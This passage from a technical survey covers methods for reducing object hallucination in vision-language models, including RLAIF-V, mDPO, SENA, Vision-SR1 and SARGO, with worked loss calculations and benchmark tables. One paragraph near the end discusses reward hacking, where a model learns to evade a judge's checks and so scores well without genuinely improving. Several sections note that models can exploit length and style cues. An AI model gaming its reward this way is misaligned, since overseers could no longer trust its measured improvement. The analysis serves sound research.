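For the kitchen caption discussed earlier, the claims might be that a man is leaning against a refrigerator, the refrigerator holds bottles, it holds a bowl, and a microwave stands on the left. If the judge rejects the last two, the score is −2. A second response with one rejected claim scores −1 and becomes the chosen response in the pair. The questions can cover attributes, positions and text in the image, and each "No" applies to only one claim. Like the self-check, they don't detect anything the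 response leaves out.

Splitting a description into claims requires a separate model. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for this, using 2,000 examples from the 70-billion-parameter version. The fine-tuned model processes only text, so it adds no information about the image, but even the self-feedback version of the method depends on it to turn responses into questions.

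Counting rejected claims favours short responses. Suppose the judge rejects two of ten claims in one response and one of four in another. The longer response has a smaller share of rejected claims, at 20% compared with 25%, but the shorter one has fewer. Yu and colleagues tried both measures, and the count worked better. After training with the count, 13.3% of responses on the captioning test Object HalBench had a hallucinated object, compared with 27.1% with the share. To limit the bias towards brevity, they drop pairs with very short chosen responses until the chosen and rejected responses differ in length by less than one word on average. They then use at most two pairs per prompt.

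Yu and colleagues also tested whether splitting responses into claims helps. LLaVA-NeXT-34B judged responses either claim by claim or as a whole, using a long prompt with points for objects, attributes, relations and helpfulness. People agreed with 96.7% of the preference pairs from the claim-based judgments and 66.7% of those from the overall scores, though these figures are consistent with a sample of only 30 pairs and count ties as agreement. Before training, 54.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses had a hallucinated object. Training on the claim-based pairs reduced this to 20.6%, while training on the pairs from overall scores reduced it only to 53.1%.

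This is hard to reconcile with the CSR experiments, where LLaVA-1.5-7B chose between two whole responses and CHAIR_S fell from 48.8 to 24.0. Choosing one of two responses may be easier than scoring each on a scale with few points. The CSR baseline may also have benefited from shorter captions, since its coverage is unknown.

### Learning from its own feedback

In most of their experiments, Yu and colleagues used LLaVA-NeXT-34B to judge the responses of the much smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the self-feedback experiment, OmniLMM, an open model with 12 billion parameters, both wrote the responses and judged the claims. It trained for four rounds of 4,000 prompts each. The version writing the responses changed from round to round, but the judge apparently stayed the same, whereas in the original self-rewarding loop the judge changes too.

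The table gives the percentage of responses with a hallucination. Object HalBench counts only hallucinated objects. For MHumanEval, people checked 146 responses for any kind of hallucination. For MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 judged answers to 96 questions.

| Model | Judge | Object HalBench | MHumanEval | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniLMM-12B | – | 19.4 | 52.7 | 36.5 |
| After RLAIF-V | Itself | 4.5 | 35.6 | 32.3 |
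| Best of 16 responses | Itself | 4.5 | 29.5 | 26.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | – | 54.5 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| After RLAIF-V | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 10.5 | 44.5 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4V | – | 13.6 | 45.9 | 28.1 |

OmniLMM reduced its object hallucinations by 77% without feedback from a stronger vision model, and its hallucination rate ended up below GPT-4V's on two of the three tests. The human evaluation is the most convincing evidence, since the share of responses with hallucinations fell by 17.1 points, about three standard errors if we treat the two sets of responses as independent. That is a relative drop of 32%, much smaller than the drop for objects. These methods correct object errors best, and more than a third of OmniLMM's responses still contained an error of some kind.

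The "best of 16" row uses the trained model as a judge again. After DPO, the change in a response's probability relative to the reference copy can serve as a reward, as in the DPO formula. Yu and colleagues divide it by the number of tokens $T$:

$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

OmniLMM writes 16 responses, and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. Without the division by $T$, short responses tend to get higher rewards. When Yu and colleagues used this undivided reward to choose among 64 responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the chosen ones were 7.7 words shorter than average. Dividing by $T$ made the chosen ones 3.9 words longer than average.

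OmniLMM was already a fairly good model, so the result may not hold for weaker ones. The quality of the judge also matters, even when the questions are simple. When OmniLMM judged LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses, 33.0% of the trained model's responses contained a hallucinated object, compared with 20.6% when LLaVA-NeXT-34B was the judge.

Han and colleagues tried self-feedback on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model wrote three responses to each prompt and answered questions about them, and the one with fewer "No" answers became the chosen response. For image descriptions, they asked only whether objects were present, which worked better than also asking about attributes and relations. For answers to other questions, GPT-4 extracted claims about attributes and relations from the text. The training used no object labels or feedback from another vision model.

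One run of DPO lowered the share of responses with a hallucinated object on Object HalBench from 53.6% to 4.7%, and AMBER's Hal score from 36.4 to 10.3. Both results are lower than the 10.5% and 16.4 that RLAIF-V reached with a 34B judge. Large reductions therefore do not require OSCAR's tree search or its labelled gate. Questions about single objects may give a better training signal than questions about whole sentences, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to be sure.

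On MMHal-Bench, which covers more than objects, Han and colleagues reduced hallucinations only from 51.0% to 44.8%, while RLAIF-V with the larger judge reached 32.3%. This fits the hand-checked answers, in which LLaVA-1.5-7B was much less reliable about attributes and relations. The gains were also smaller on a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the Object HalBench figure fell from 15.1% to 11.5% and AMBER's Hal score fell only from 26.6 to 25.2.

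Yu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated objects in 10.1% of its responses after training on preference pairs in which both responses came from the model, but in 25.7% when human-corrected responses replaced the chosen ones. They suspect that the human text introduced superficial differences within the pairs, which the model learned instead of accuracy. But pairs from another model are not harmful in general. Those that OmniLMM wrote and judged reduced hallucination in four other models, including both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM itself.

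## Turning scores into preference pairs and weight updates

DPO uses only the order of two responses, so after a model scores several descriptions of an image, researchers must still decide which two to compare. The choice affects what the model learns because the loss acts on every difference between the two texts, including those unrelated to the image. In RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues suspected this problem when human-corrected responses worked less well than the model's own.

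### Which responses to compare

The original self-rewarding loop and CSR both pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest, which makes the preference label more reliable if the scores contain random error. Suppose half of the variation in scores reflects real differences in accuracy and the other half is independent random error, both normally distributed. The gap between the best and worst scores then averages 1.13 standard deviations with two responses and 2.06 with four. At gaps of these sizes, the chosen response is more accurate about 79% and 93% of the time, respectively.

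Sampling more responses does not help with a judge's systematic errors. If the judge gives extra points for length, or for mentioning traffic lights in street scenes, the highest-scoring response will tend to be long or to mention a traffic light.

A minimum score gap removes near-ties, where the label is little better than chance. OSCAR's minimum gap of 0.05 is small for a search whose node values run from 0 to 2. A very wide gap can also be a problem. Zhou and colleagues argue that pairs of responses from people or other models are less effective because the model can easily tell the two responses apart. In DPO, the gradient from a pair shrinks as the model learns to separate its two responses, so an obvious pair soon contributes little to training.

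Researchers can also compare whole responses or two continuations of the same text. If both responses start with the text $s$ and continue with $a$ or $b$, the shared part cancels:

$$\log \pi(s,a) - \log \pi(s,b) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s)$$

When two continuations share a prefix, the prefix's probability cancels out in both the model being trained and the reference copy, so the loss changes only the probabilities of the continuations. When the two descriptions are written separately, the loss acts on every token. If the rejected description has 80 tokens and only four of them name an invented traffic light, the loss also lowers the probability of the other 76, many of which may be accurate. Shared prefixes give a more precise signal, but comparing single sentences provides little information about the whole description, such as where it should stop. OSCAR uses both kinds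 of pair.

Finally, a method can keep the same pairs throughout training or build new ones each round, as CSR and OSCAR do. With fixed pairs, the model may keep training against mistakes it no longer makes, while new pairs reflect its current mistakes. The round-by-round results in both papers don't show how much this matters, because the later models have had more training as well as newer pairs.

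### One update by hand

The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,(1-\sigma(m))\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

where $m$ is again the margin between the two responses. The terms in square brackets give the direction of the update, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front sets its strength.

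Suppose the chosen description mentions only a bus, the rejected one adds an invented traffic light, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After some training, the chosen description is 7.4 times as probable as under the reference copy, and the rejected one is 403 times less probable. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 2 and −6, so the margin is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. Since $\sigma(0.8)$ is 0.69, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37 and the strength of the next update is 0.1 × (1 − 0.69) = 0.031. The table compares this case with three others.

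| $\log \rho(y_w)$ | $\log \rho(y_l)$ | Margin | Loss | Update strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.050 |
| 2 | −6 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.031 |
| −2 | −10 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.031 |
| −6 | 2 | −0.8 | 1.17 | 0.069 |

When the logarithms are −2 and −10, the loss is the same as in the worked example, although the accurate description has become 7.4 times less probable. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so training can lower the probability of both. The lost probability then goes to other responses that nobody has compared. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, observed that the chosen response often becomes less probable when researchers apply DPO to vision-language models. They added a second loss, the anchor, which involves only the chosen response:

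$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \delta\big)$$

With $\delta$ at its default of 0, this loss is 0.60 if $\log \rho(y_w)$ is 2 and 0.80 if it is −2, so it differs between the two cases that DPO treats as equal.

### Pairs without a judge

Some methods skip the scoring and try to make one of the two responses worse from the start. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension*, introduced STIC, which builds its pairs from 6,000 unlabelled COCO images. For the chosen response, a long prompt guides the model through the subjects, setting, mood, colours and composition of the image. The rejected response comes from one of two sources, with equal probability:

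- a misleading prompt, such as "Describe the image with imaginative objects that may exist in the scene";
- an ordinary prompt with a corrupted image, which has either distorted colours or a lower resolution.

During training, both responses appear as answers to an ordinary request for a description, so the model learns to answer a short request as it would answer the long prompt. The loss also includes a small term that raises the probability of the chosen response, much like the anchor. STIC gets some outside help, because GPT-4 supplied the prompts. Its second stage also reuses 5,000 instruction examples with their original answers, adding the model's own image description to each question.

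STIC raised LLaVA-1.6-7B's average score on seven benchmarks from 54.7 to 58.7. Training on only the chosen responses gave 71.8 on ScienceQA, compared with 75.3 for the full method, so the rejected responses helped. But the benchmarks cover subjects such as science, charts and reading text in images, and none measures how many objects a model hallucinates.

*Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a simpler method, SeVa. LLaVA-1.5 answers the same question twice, once with the original image and once with a distorted copy. The first answer becomes the chosen response and the second the rejected one. SeVa discards pairs with identical answers, which removed about half of the original 16,000.

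Zhu and colleagues tried six kinds of distortion on the 7B model. The score on MM-Vet, a test of general abilities, rose from 30.5 to 33.7 with mirrored images, 37.2 with weak noise and 34.6 with strong noise. They conclude that the most useful rejected answers are wrong but plausible. POPE accuracy rose by nearly the same amount with all three distortions, from 85.9 to 86.7 with mirrored images and weak noise, and to 86.6 with strong noise. Since a mirrored photograph contains the same objects as the original, the POPE gain probably does not depend on rejected answers that get the objects wrong.

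In *Beyond Human Data*, Tan, Cao and colleagues had the model write the questions too. In their method, SENA, LLaVA-1.5-7B writes a question about an unlabelled image, checks whether it can be answered from the image, and replaces it if not. Each image also gets a general request for a description. The model responds to the question and the request using the clean image, then revises its answers using its own description. These revised answers become the chosen responses, and answers from a noisy image become the rejected ones. An additional loss raises the probability of the revised description.

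### What happens to hallucination without a judge

Chen and colleagues report that STIC raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's Hal score on AMBER from 31.2 to 35.8 and its coverage from 49.6 to 52.1, which would mean that the model learned to describe more of the image and hallucinated more often. Their STIC scores are identical to those that Tan and colleagues published earlier, on every AMBER measure and on MM-Vet, but Tan and colleagues measured a Hal of 35.1 and a coverage of 51.8 for the untrained model. The two papers probably tested the untrained model under different conditions, so the increase in Hal that Chen and colleagues report is unreliable. Against Tan and colleagues' baseline, STIC raised Hal by 0.7 points, or about seven of AMBER's 1,004 descriptions, and coverage by 0.3 points.

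All measurements in the table below come from Tan and colleagues, who tested released models for most methods and ran the published code for STIC. "Noisy-image pairs" refers to one round of SENA without the question check, the revision or the additional loss.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | What decides the order of the pair | CHAIR | Hal | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | 35.1 | 51.8 |
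| Noisy-image pairs | Image quality | 7.4 | 34.4 | 51.0 |
| STIC | Prompt or image quality | 7.6 | 35.8 | 52.1 |
| SeVa | Image quality | 7.3 | 37.3 | 54.0 |
| SENA, three rounds | Image quality and revision | 4.9 | 20.5 | 49.4 |
| SIMA | The model, with a reference answer | 6.4 | 26.1 | 47.4 |
| CSR | CLIP and the model's probabilities | 3.8 | 16.9 | 45.0 |
| RLAIF-V | A 34B model | 2.9 | 16.0 | 50.2 |

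Pairs made only by worsening the prompt or image did not noticeably reduce hallucination in descriptions. All three methods that score or compare responses reduced it, although coverage also fell. The methods differ in data and training too, so the table does not isolate the judge's effect, but it does suggest that corrupting the image is not an adequate substitute for a judge.

One likely reason is that nobody checks the chosen response. More than a third of LLaVA-1.5-7B's ordinary descriptions on AMBER contain a hallucination, and such a description can still become the chosen response if it came from the clean image. The rejected response may also be vague without being wrong. In an example from Deng and colleagues, the image is a photograph of a child with a birthday cake. The response to a low-resolution version describes an indoor setting with a blurred background, and the chosen response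 adds a grey T-shirt, a wooden table and chairs. Training on a pair like this favours detail over caution, whether or not the model can see the detail reliably. This would fit the SeVa result, where coverage and Hal both rose by 2.2 points while the share of hallucinated objects fell slightly.

SENA reduces hallucination, but its full version also asks the model to check questions and revise answers, and adds a loss that raises the probability of the model's own descriptions. Adding only the question check to the noisy-image pairs lowered Hal from 34.4 to 30.4 after one round, adding only the revision lowered it to 31.4, and adding only the description loss lowered it to 30.8. With all three, it fell to 25.2. SENA has no separate scoring step, but the question check and the revision, unlike the description loss, still rely on the model's judgement.

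### Learning a preference without using the image

Even correctly labelled pairs do not guarantee that the model learns to look at the image. The logarithm of the ratio in the DPO loss can be split into two parts:

$$\log \rho(y \mid v) = a(y) + b(v,y)$$

Here $a(y)$ is the change that training makes regardless of the image, and $b(v,y)$ is the change that depends on the particular image $v$. DPO adds them, so a larger difference in $a$ between the chosen and rejected responses lowers the loss just as well as a larger difference in $b$. If the chosen responses are usually formal and the rejected ones casual, the model can learn to prefer formal text and ignore the images.

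Wang and colleagues tested for this by training Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, the dataset that GPT-4V rated, once with the images and once without. On MMHal-Bench, the version trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better, so the images had added little to ordinary DPO on this test.

The result is limited because MMHal-Bench is small and the different models that wrote the answers in VLFeedback may have styles that are easy to tell apart. Pairs written by a single model under the same conditions should contain fewer such cues, and this experiment does not show how strongly the problem affects them.

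To make the image matter, Wang and colleagues added a loss that compares two images with the same response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w \mid v) - \beta \log \rho(y_w \mid v')\big)$$

The second image, $v'$, is a random crop that covers less than 20% of the original. Since the response is the same on both sides, $a(y_w)$ cancels and only the difference in $b$ remains. Suppose training has raised the logarithm for the chosen response by 4 with both images. The margin in this loss is then 0.1 × (4 − 4) = 0, so the loss stays at its starting value of 0.69. The loss can fall only if the chosen response becomes more probable with the full image than with the crop.

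Their method, mDPO, adds this loss and the anchor to ordinary DPO. The table gives results for the same 10,000 pairs. CHAIR_S comes from Object HalBench, and Hal and coverage come from AMBER.

| Model and training | CHAIR_S | Hal | Coverage | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, none | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 | 58% |
| DPO | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 | 56% |
| mDPO | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 | 42% |
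| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 | 57% |
| DPO | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 | 65% |
| mDPO | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 | 54% |

Both models hallucinated less on all three benchmarks when trained with mDPO than with ordinary DPO. On Bunny, coverage fell by 8.2 points, so part of the improvement may come from saying less, although Wang and colleagues call the loss of coverage minor. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, coverage stayed slightly above its original level, which makes the improvement there more convincing.

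Most of the gain came from the image loss. Without it, Bunny's CHAIR_S was 40.3, compared with 34.3 without the anchor and 27.0 with both. Using an unrelated image as the second image gave 40.7, probably because the model could tell the two images apart without using fine visual detail. Bunny also became much better at rejecting questions with a false premise about the image. Its average score on these, out of 6, was 0.83 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. Its score on questions about attributes fell from 3.92 to 3.08, although each of these averages covers only a few questions.

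The image loss cannot correct a wrong label. If the chosen description of a street includes an invented traffic light, the full image may well make those words more probable than a small crop of the pavement does. Training would then strengthen the link between streets and traffic lights, so the response would depend more on the image but on the wrong features.

### When length or style becomes the lesson

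The pairs in STIC show how a model can learn a cue in the text. For a photograph of a dinner party, the chosen response describes a liqueur bottle and wine glasses on a table. The rejected response, generated with a misleading prompt, invites the reader to imagine things "just out of frame" and gives a numbered list of them. The two are easy to tell apart without the photograph. If training makes the opening words of the chosen response 55 times more probable and those of the rejected response 55 times less probable, the margin is already about 0.8, even if the probabilities of words about objects have not changed. The model was already unlikely to write such a list in answer to an ordinary request, so making it even less likely does little for its normal descriptions.

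SENA can introduce a similar difference, because only the chosen answers are revised, using a prompt for "a more precise and concise response". When Tan and colleagues asked how many mobile phones a picture showed, the original LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered in a full sentence that there were two. SENA answered "1", which is correct but also differs in style.

Length is another such cue, since RLAIF-V's count of rejected claims favours short responses and CSR's summed rewards favour long ones. Models trained with SeVa wrote longer answers on two open-ended benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as more detailed and meaningful output, but length alone does not show that the added details are correct.

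One should first check whether the chosen and rejected responses differ in average length. To check for differences in style, one can train a classifier to identify the chosen response from the text alone and test it on pairs from new images. If it is right 90% of the time, the pairs contain a strong cue that does not require the image. That cue may be style, but it may also be hallucinations that are predictable from the text, such as a traffic light in every street scene. A second classifier that uses only length, formatting and opening words can help separate the two.

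These checks show only what a model could learn from the pairs. Training without images, as Wang and colleagues did, directly tests what it does learn. Shuffling the images among the pairs would serve the same purpose and keep the input format unchanged. In both cases, any improvement that remains cannot come from matching the text to the right image. Another test requires less compute: on pairs the model has not trained on, compute the margin with the correct image and again with a different one. If the margin hardly changes, the preference depends mostly on the text.

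Shared prefixes reduce these differences, as do the uniform sampling settings and length filter in RLAIF-V. Filtering only works for cues that researchers have thought of, whereas the image loss in mDPO cancels any preference that doesn't depend on the image. But mDPO also keeps the ordinary DPO loss, so the model can still learn a preference for length or style in addition to the visual one.

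## Rewarding the visual description during reinforcement learning

If a model writes eight descriptions of a photograph and DPO compares only the best with the worst, the other six go unused. Reinforcement learning can use the score of every description directly. It also lets researchers combine several scores, such as accuracy and completeness, into one reward.

### Group-relative policy optimization

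The methods in this section all build on group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model samples a group of $G$ responses to the same image and prompt, and each response gets a reward $r_i$. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, define the advantage of a response as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

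where std is the standard deviation. If the advantage is positive, the update makes every token of the response more probable, and if it is negative, less probable. A limit on the size of each update keeps the model from changing too quickly, and many versions add a penalty for moving away from a reference copy.

Suppose four descriptions of a street get rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.25, so the advantages are about 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −1.6. Rewards of 0.63, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.56 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. GRPO can therefore amplify small differences that are only noise in the judge's scores.

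All tokens in a response share one advantage, so the accurate words in a bad description become less probable along with the invented ones, as happens with DPO.

### Vision-SR1: answering without the image

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, reward a description if the model can answer a question from it. Training has three steps:

1. The model sees an image and a question, then writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. It gets the answer reward if the answer matches the correct one in the dataset.
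2. The same model gets the question and the description but not the image, and answers again. If this answer is also correct, it gets the visual reward.
3. GRPO computes a separate advantage for each reward, and the loss gives the two equal weight.

Both rewards include a bonus for following the required format. The model contributes to the reward by reading the description and trying to answer from it. Both steps check its answer against the dataset's. Vision-SR1 therefore needs no labelled objects and no other model as a judge, but each of its 47,000 training questions needs a known answer.

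A false description can still lead to the right answer. Suppose a photograph shows a blue bus and no traffic light. The model is asked "What colour is the bus?" and writes four descriptions.

| Description | Answer without the image | Visual reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A blue bus drives down the street." | Blue | 1 | +1 |
| "A blue bus waits at a traffic light." | Blue | 1 | +1 |
| "A bus drives down the street." | Red (a guess) | 0 | −1 |
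| "A red bus drives down the street." | Red | 0 | −1 |

The invented traffic light is not penalised because the question is about the colour. The third description is true but gets the same advantage as the false one below it. Checking against the known answer does catch the red bus, which a model that misread the colour might have accepted when judging its own text, but the check covers only what the question asks about.

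It is unclear how directly the visual reward affects the description. In the printed loss, the visual advantage applies to the tokens of the second step, the reasoning and answer the model writes without the image. Only the answer reward applies to the first step, in which the model writes the description. If the code follows these formulas, the visual reward mainly trains the model to reason from text and changes its descriptions only indirectly. Results on text-only tests fit this reading. With the visual reward, the 7B model scored 56.1 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 53.4 after training with the answer reward alone.

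The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and one model from another family, MiMo-VL-7B. Their baseline used the same data but only the answer reward. HallusionBench consists of yes/no questions designed to reveal whether a model ignores an image or misreads it. It is one of the seven benchmarks in the average.

| Model | Training | HallusionBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 27.1 | 35.5 |
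| | Answer reward | 67.4 | 47.1 |
| | Vision-SR1 | 68.3 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 51.7 | 41.5 |
| | Answer reward | 66.6 | 50.7 |
| | Vision-SR1 | 68.9 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | None | 71.9 | 44.4 |
| | Answer reward | 74.3 | 46.0 |
| | Vision-SR1 | 75.6 | 49.5 |

On HallusionBench, most of the improvement came from the answer reward, and the visual reward added between 0.9 and 2.3 points. The untrained 3B model scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its large gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form. The paper's text overstates the advantage over the baseline on MMMU-Pro and MMMU, which test college-level subjects. It compares Vision-SR1's 40.7 and 52.2 with 34.9 and 42.8, but those lower scores are from an earlier model trained only on mathematics. The baseline trained on the same data as Vision-SR1 scored 39.8 and 51.8.

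Another experiment measured how often a model answers correctly although its description is insufficient. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to answer each question from the description alone, and the researchers counted the cases where it failed but the model's own answer was right. For the 3B model, the seven published rates average 8.4% with the visual reward and 9.1% without it. For the 7B model, they average 8.7% in both cases. (The averages printed in the paper are higher and favour Vision-SR1 slightly more, perhaps because they weight the benchmarks differently.) These results provide little evidence that the reward improves descriptions. The measure also would not detect the invented traffic light, since the colour of the bus is enough to answer the question.

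Vision-SR1 adds little training time for a method with two passes, taking about 13 hours for 20 training steps compared with 10.5 for ordinary GRPO. But the paper reports no CHAIR, POPE or AMBER scores, so the method's effect on invented objects in ordinary descriptions is unknown.

### SARGO: deciding which words get the credit

*SARGO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that every word receives the same advantage. It uses object labels to reward the whole description, then uses the model's own probabilities to distribute that reward among the tokens.

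A program finds the COCO objects in a description and compares them with the image's labels and human captions. The hallucination reward is

$$r_{\text{hall}} = 1 - 0.7\,h_{\text{obj}} - 0.3\,h_{\text{resp}}$$

where $h_{\text{obj}}$ is the share of mentioned object categories that are absent, and $h_{\text{resp}}$ is 1 if any are absent and 0 otherwise. A description with a real bus, person and bench and an invented traffic light gets 1 − 0.175 − 0.3 = 0.525.

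The overall reward also depends on coverage, length and repetition, each compared with a description the model wrote before training. If that description covered 80% of the labelled objects and the new one covers 40%, the model gets half the credit for accuracy. This prevents the model from earning a high reward just by saying less.

To distribute the reward, the researchers compute the model's probability for each token of the description twice, first with the ordinary prompt and then with a prompt that also includes the object labels, any scene labels and human captions. These annotations should make "bench" more probable and "traffic light" less probable. The ratio of the two probabilities indicates how well the annotations support a token. The researchers limit the ratio to between 1/3 and 3, then express it relative to the average for the description.

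SARGO computes one advantage from the overall reward and another from the hallucination reward alone. It uses the ratios only if both have the same sign. The effective advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_{i,t} = A_i\,e^{s_i a_{i,t}}$$

where $A_i$ is the overall advantage and $a_{i,t}$ is the logarithm of the relative ratio. The gate $s_i$ is 1 if both advantages are positive, −1 if both are negative, and 0 if they disagree. Suppose the relative ratio is 2 for "bench" and 0.5 for "traffic light".

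| Overall advantage | Hallucination advantage | Effect on "bench" | Effect on "traffic light" |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Positive | +2 | +0.5 |
| −1 | Negative | −0.5 | −2 |
| +1 | Negative | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | Positive | −1 | −1 |

The update mainly reinforces the bench in a good description and mainly suppresses the traffic light in a bad one. The description in the last row might be accurate but leave out too much. Penalizing its least supported words most would not correct the omission, so SARGO treats all its words equally. The gate and ratios never reverse the sign of the overall advantage, so an invented traffic light in a good description still becomes more probable, though by less than the bench.

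SARGO is only partly self-rewarding. The reward comes from labels and captions, and the model uses the same annotations to compute the second set of probabilities. The model itself contributes only the change in its probabilities when it is given these annotations. The researchers did not test ratios computed without the annotations, so the results do not show how well the model could guide the updates by itself.

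They trained three models on 10,000 COCO images, sampling eight descriptions of each. In the GRPO rows, the overall reward is the same, but every token in a response gets the same weight. CHAIR_S comes from Object HalBench, Hal and coverage come from AMBER, and the last column gives the percentage of sentences in which GPT-4o-mini found a hallucination.

| Model | Training | CHAIR_S | Hal | Coverage | Hallucinated sentences |
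|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | 55.0 | 60.8 | 74.2 | 34.5 |
| | GRPO | 45.3 | 46.4 | 71.5 | 25.2 |
| | SARGO | 34.7 | 36.7 | 76.2 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 54.7 | 60.5 | 74.7 | 30.3 |
| | GRPO | 44.7 | 43.3 | 74.2 | 25.8 |
| | SARGO | 35.3 | 40.1 | 76.3 | 15.7 |
| Gemma3-4B | None | 54.3 | 54.0 | 68.7 | 24.8 |
| | GRPO | 47.0 | 46.7 | 69.5 | 19.7 |
| | SARGO | 30.7 | 35.6 | 70.2 | 17.8 |

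SARGO reduced hallucination on all three models while slightly increasing coverage. Most methods discussed so far reduced coverage, with mDPO lowering it from 74.2 to 68.8 on Qwen3-VL-4B. The reward and CHAIR both use COCO categories, but Hal on AMBER also fell by at least a third. The drop in hallucinated sentences suggests that the improvement extends beyond these categories.

Further tests on Qwen3-VL-4B support the gate. When the overall advantage alone determined how to use the ratios, the CHAIR score on AMBER was 5.1, compared with 3.9 for the full method. Using the ratios only to reinforce good descriptions raised the Hal score from 36.7 to 47.9, so penalizing unsupported words in bad descriptions accounted for much of the benefit.

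Removing the length and repetition part of the reward lowered Hal to 6.8, but the answers became extremely short and coverage fell to 58.0.

The researchers also trained the model to imitate its own annotation-informed probabilities, without a reward. Hal barely changed, falling from 60.8 to 60.3, and adding the same imitation loss to GRPO made CHAIR worse than before training. The probabilities helped only when they determined how strongly the label-based reward applied to each token.

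### A separate judge that marks false phrases

Min and colleagues use a separate judge, Perceval, which takes an image, a question and a response and returns the exact phrases in the response that contradict the image. To train it, they collected responses from an open model such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had a stronger model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro mark the errors, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on these annotations. Perceval therefore learned what counts as an error largely from another model.

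The main reward is still based on whether the final answer is correct. Perceval changes the advantage only for the phrases it marks:

$$A'_{i,t} = A_i - \alpha\,m_{i,t}\,|A_i|$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for a token in a marked phrase and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, an advantage of 1 becomes 0.9 for a false phrase, and an advantage of −1 becomes −1.1. A hallucination in a response with the right answer is thus still reinforced almost as strongly as the rest. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.3 made the results worse, which Min and colleagues attribute to penalizing harmless words inside the marked phrases.

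On V*, a test of finding small objects in large images, the 3B model scored 60.7 before training, 80.1 with GRPO and 83.3 with Perceval. For the 7B model, the scores were 62.3, 84.3 and 86.4. V* has only 191 questions, so Perceval's advantage over GRPO is about six questions for the smaller model and four for the larger. The other benchmarks also test question answering, so these results do not measure how much Perceval reduces hallucination in free descriptions.

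Min and colleagues also looked for reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to raise its reward without the intended improvement. The share of responses that Perceval marked as hallucinated fell during training and then levelled off. They argue that reward hacking would have kept lowering this share. This is weak evidence, because the share could also level off after a model has learned to avoid some of Perceval's checks. An independent judge would be needed to distinguish this from a real improvement.

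### ClaimDiff-RL and the cost of saying less

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) relies even more on a stronger model, and the trained model supplies none of its own reward. Gemini 3 Pro Preview writes a reference caption for each image and then acts as the judge. It lists the differences between the reference and the trained model's caption, checks each one against the image, and assigns errors and their severity to either caption or both. Because the judge can mark errors in the reference, the trained model can mention something the reference left out without being penalized, provided the image supports it.

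The errors can become a reward in two ways. The actor-only reward counts just the trained model's errors, while the relative reward subtracts those of the reference:

$$R_{\text{actor}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{1.6\,D} \qquad R_{\text{rel}} = \frac12 - \frac12 \cdot \frac{E_A - E_B}{1.6\,D}$$

Here $D$ is the number of differences, and $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the weighted errors of the model and the reference. Each error counts 1, 1.25 or 1.6 depending on severity. Suppose there are four differences, and the model invents a traffic light (1.6) and leaves out a shop sign (1.25), while the reference leaves out a bench (1.25). The actor-only reward is 1 − 2.85/6.4 = 0.55, and the relative reward is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.6/6.4 = 0.375. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward, since a vague caption may give the judge nothing to compare.

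The researchers compared this with having Gemini give each caption a single score from 0 to 10. All versions started from the same Qwen3-VL-32B model, fine-tuned on Gemini's captions. Training on single scores quickly reduced hallucinations, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts. The researchers had prompted Gemini to consider coverage, but also to penalize hallucination more than omission, which probably encouraged shorter captions.

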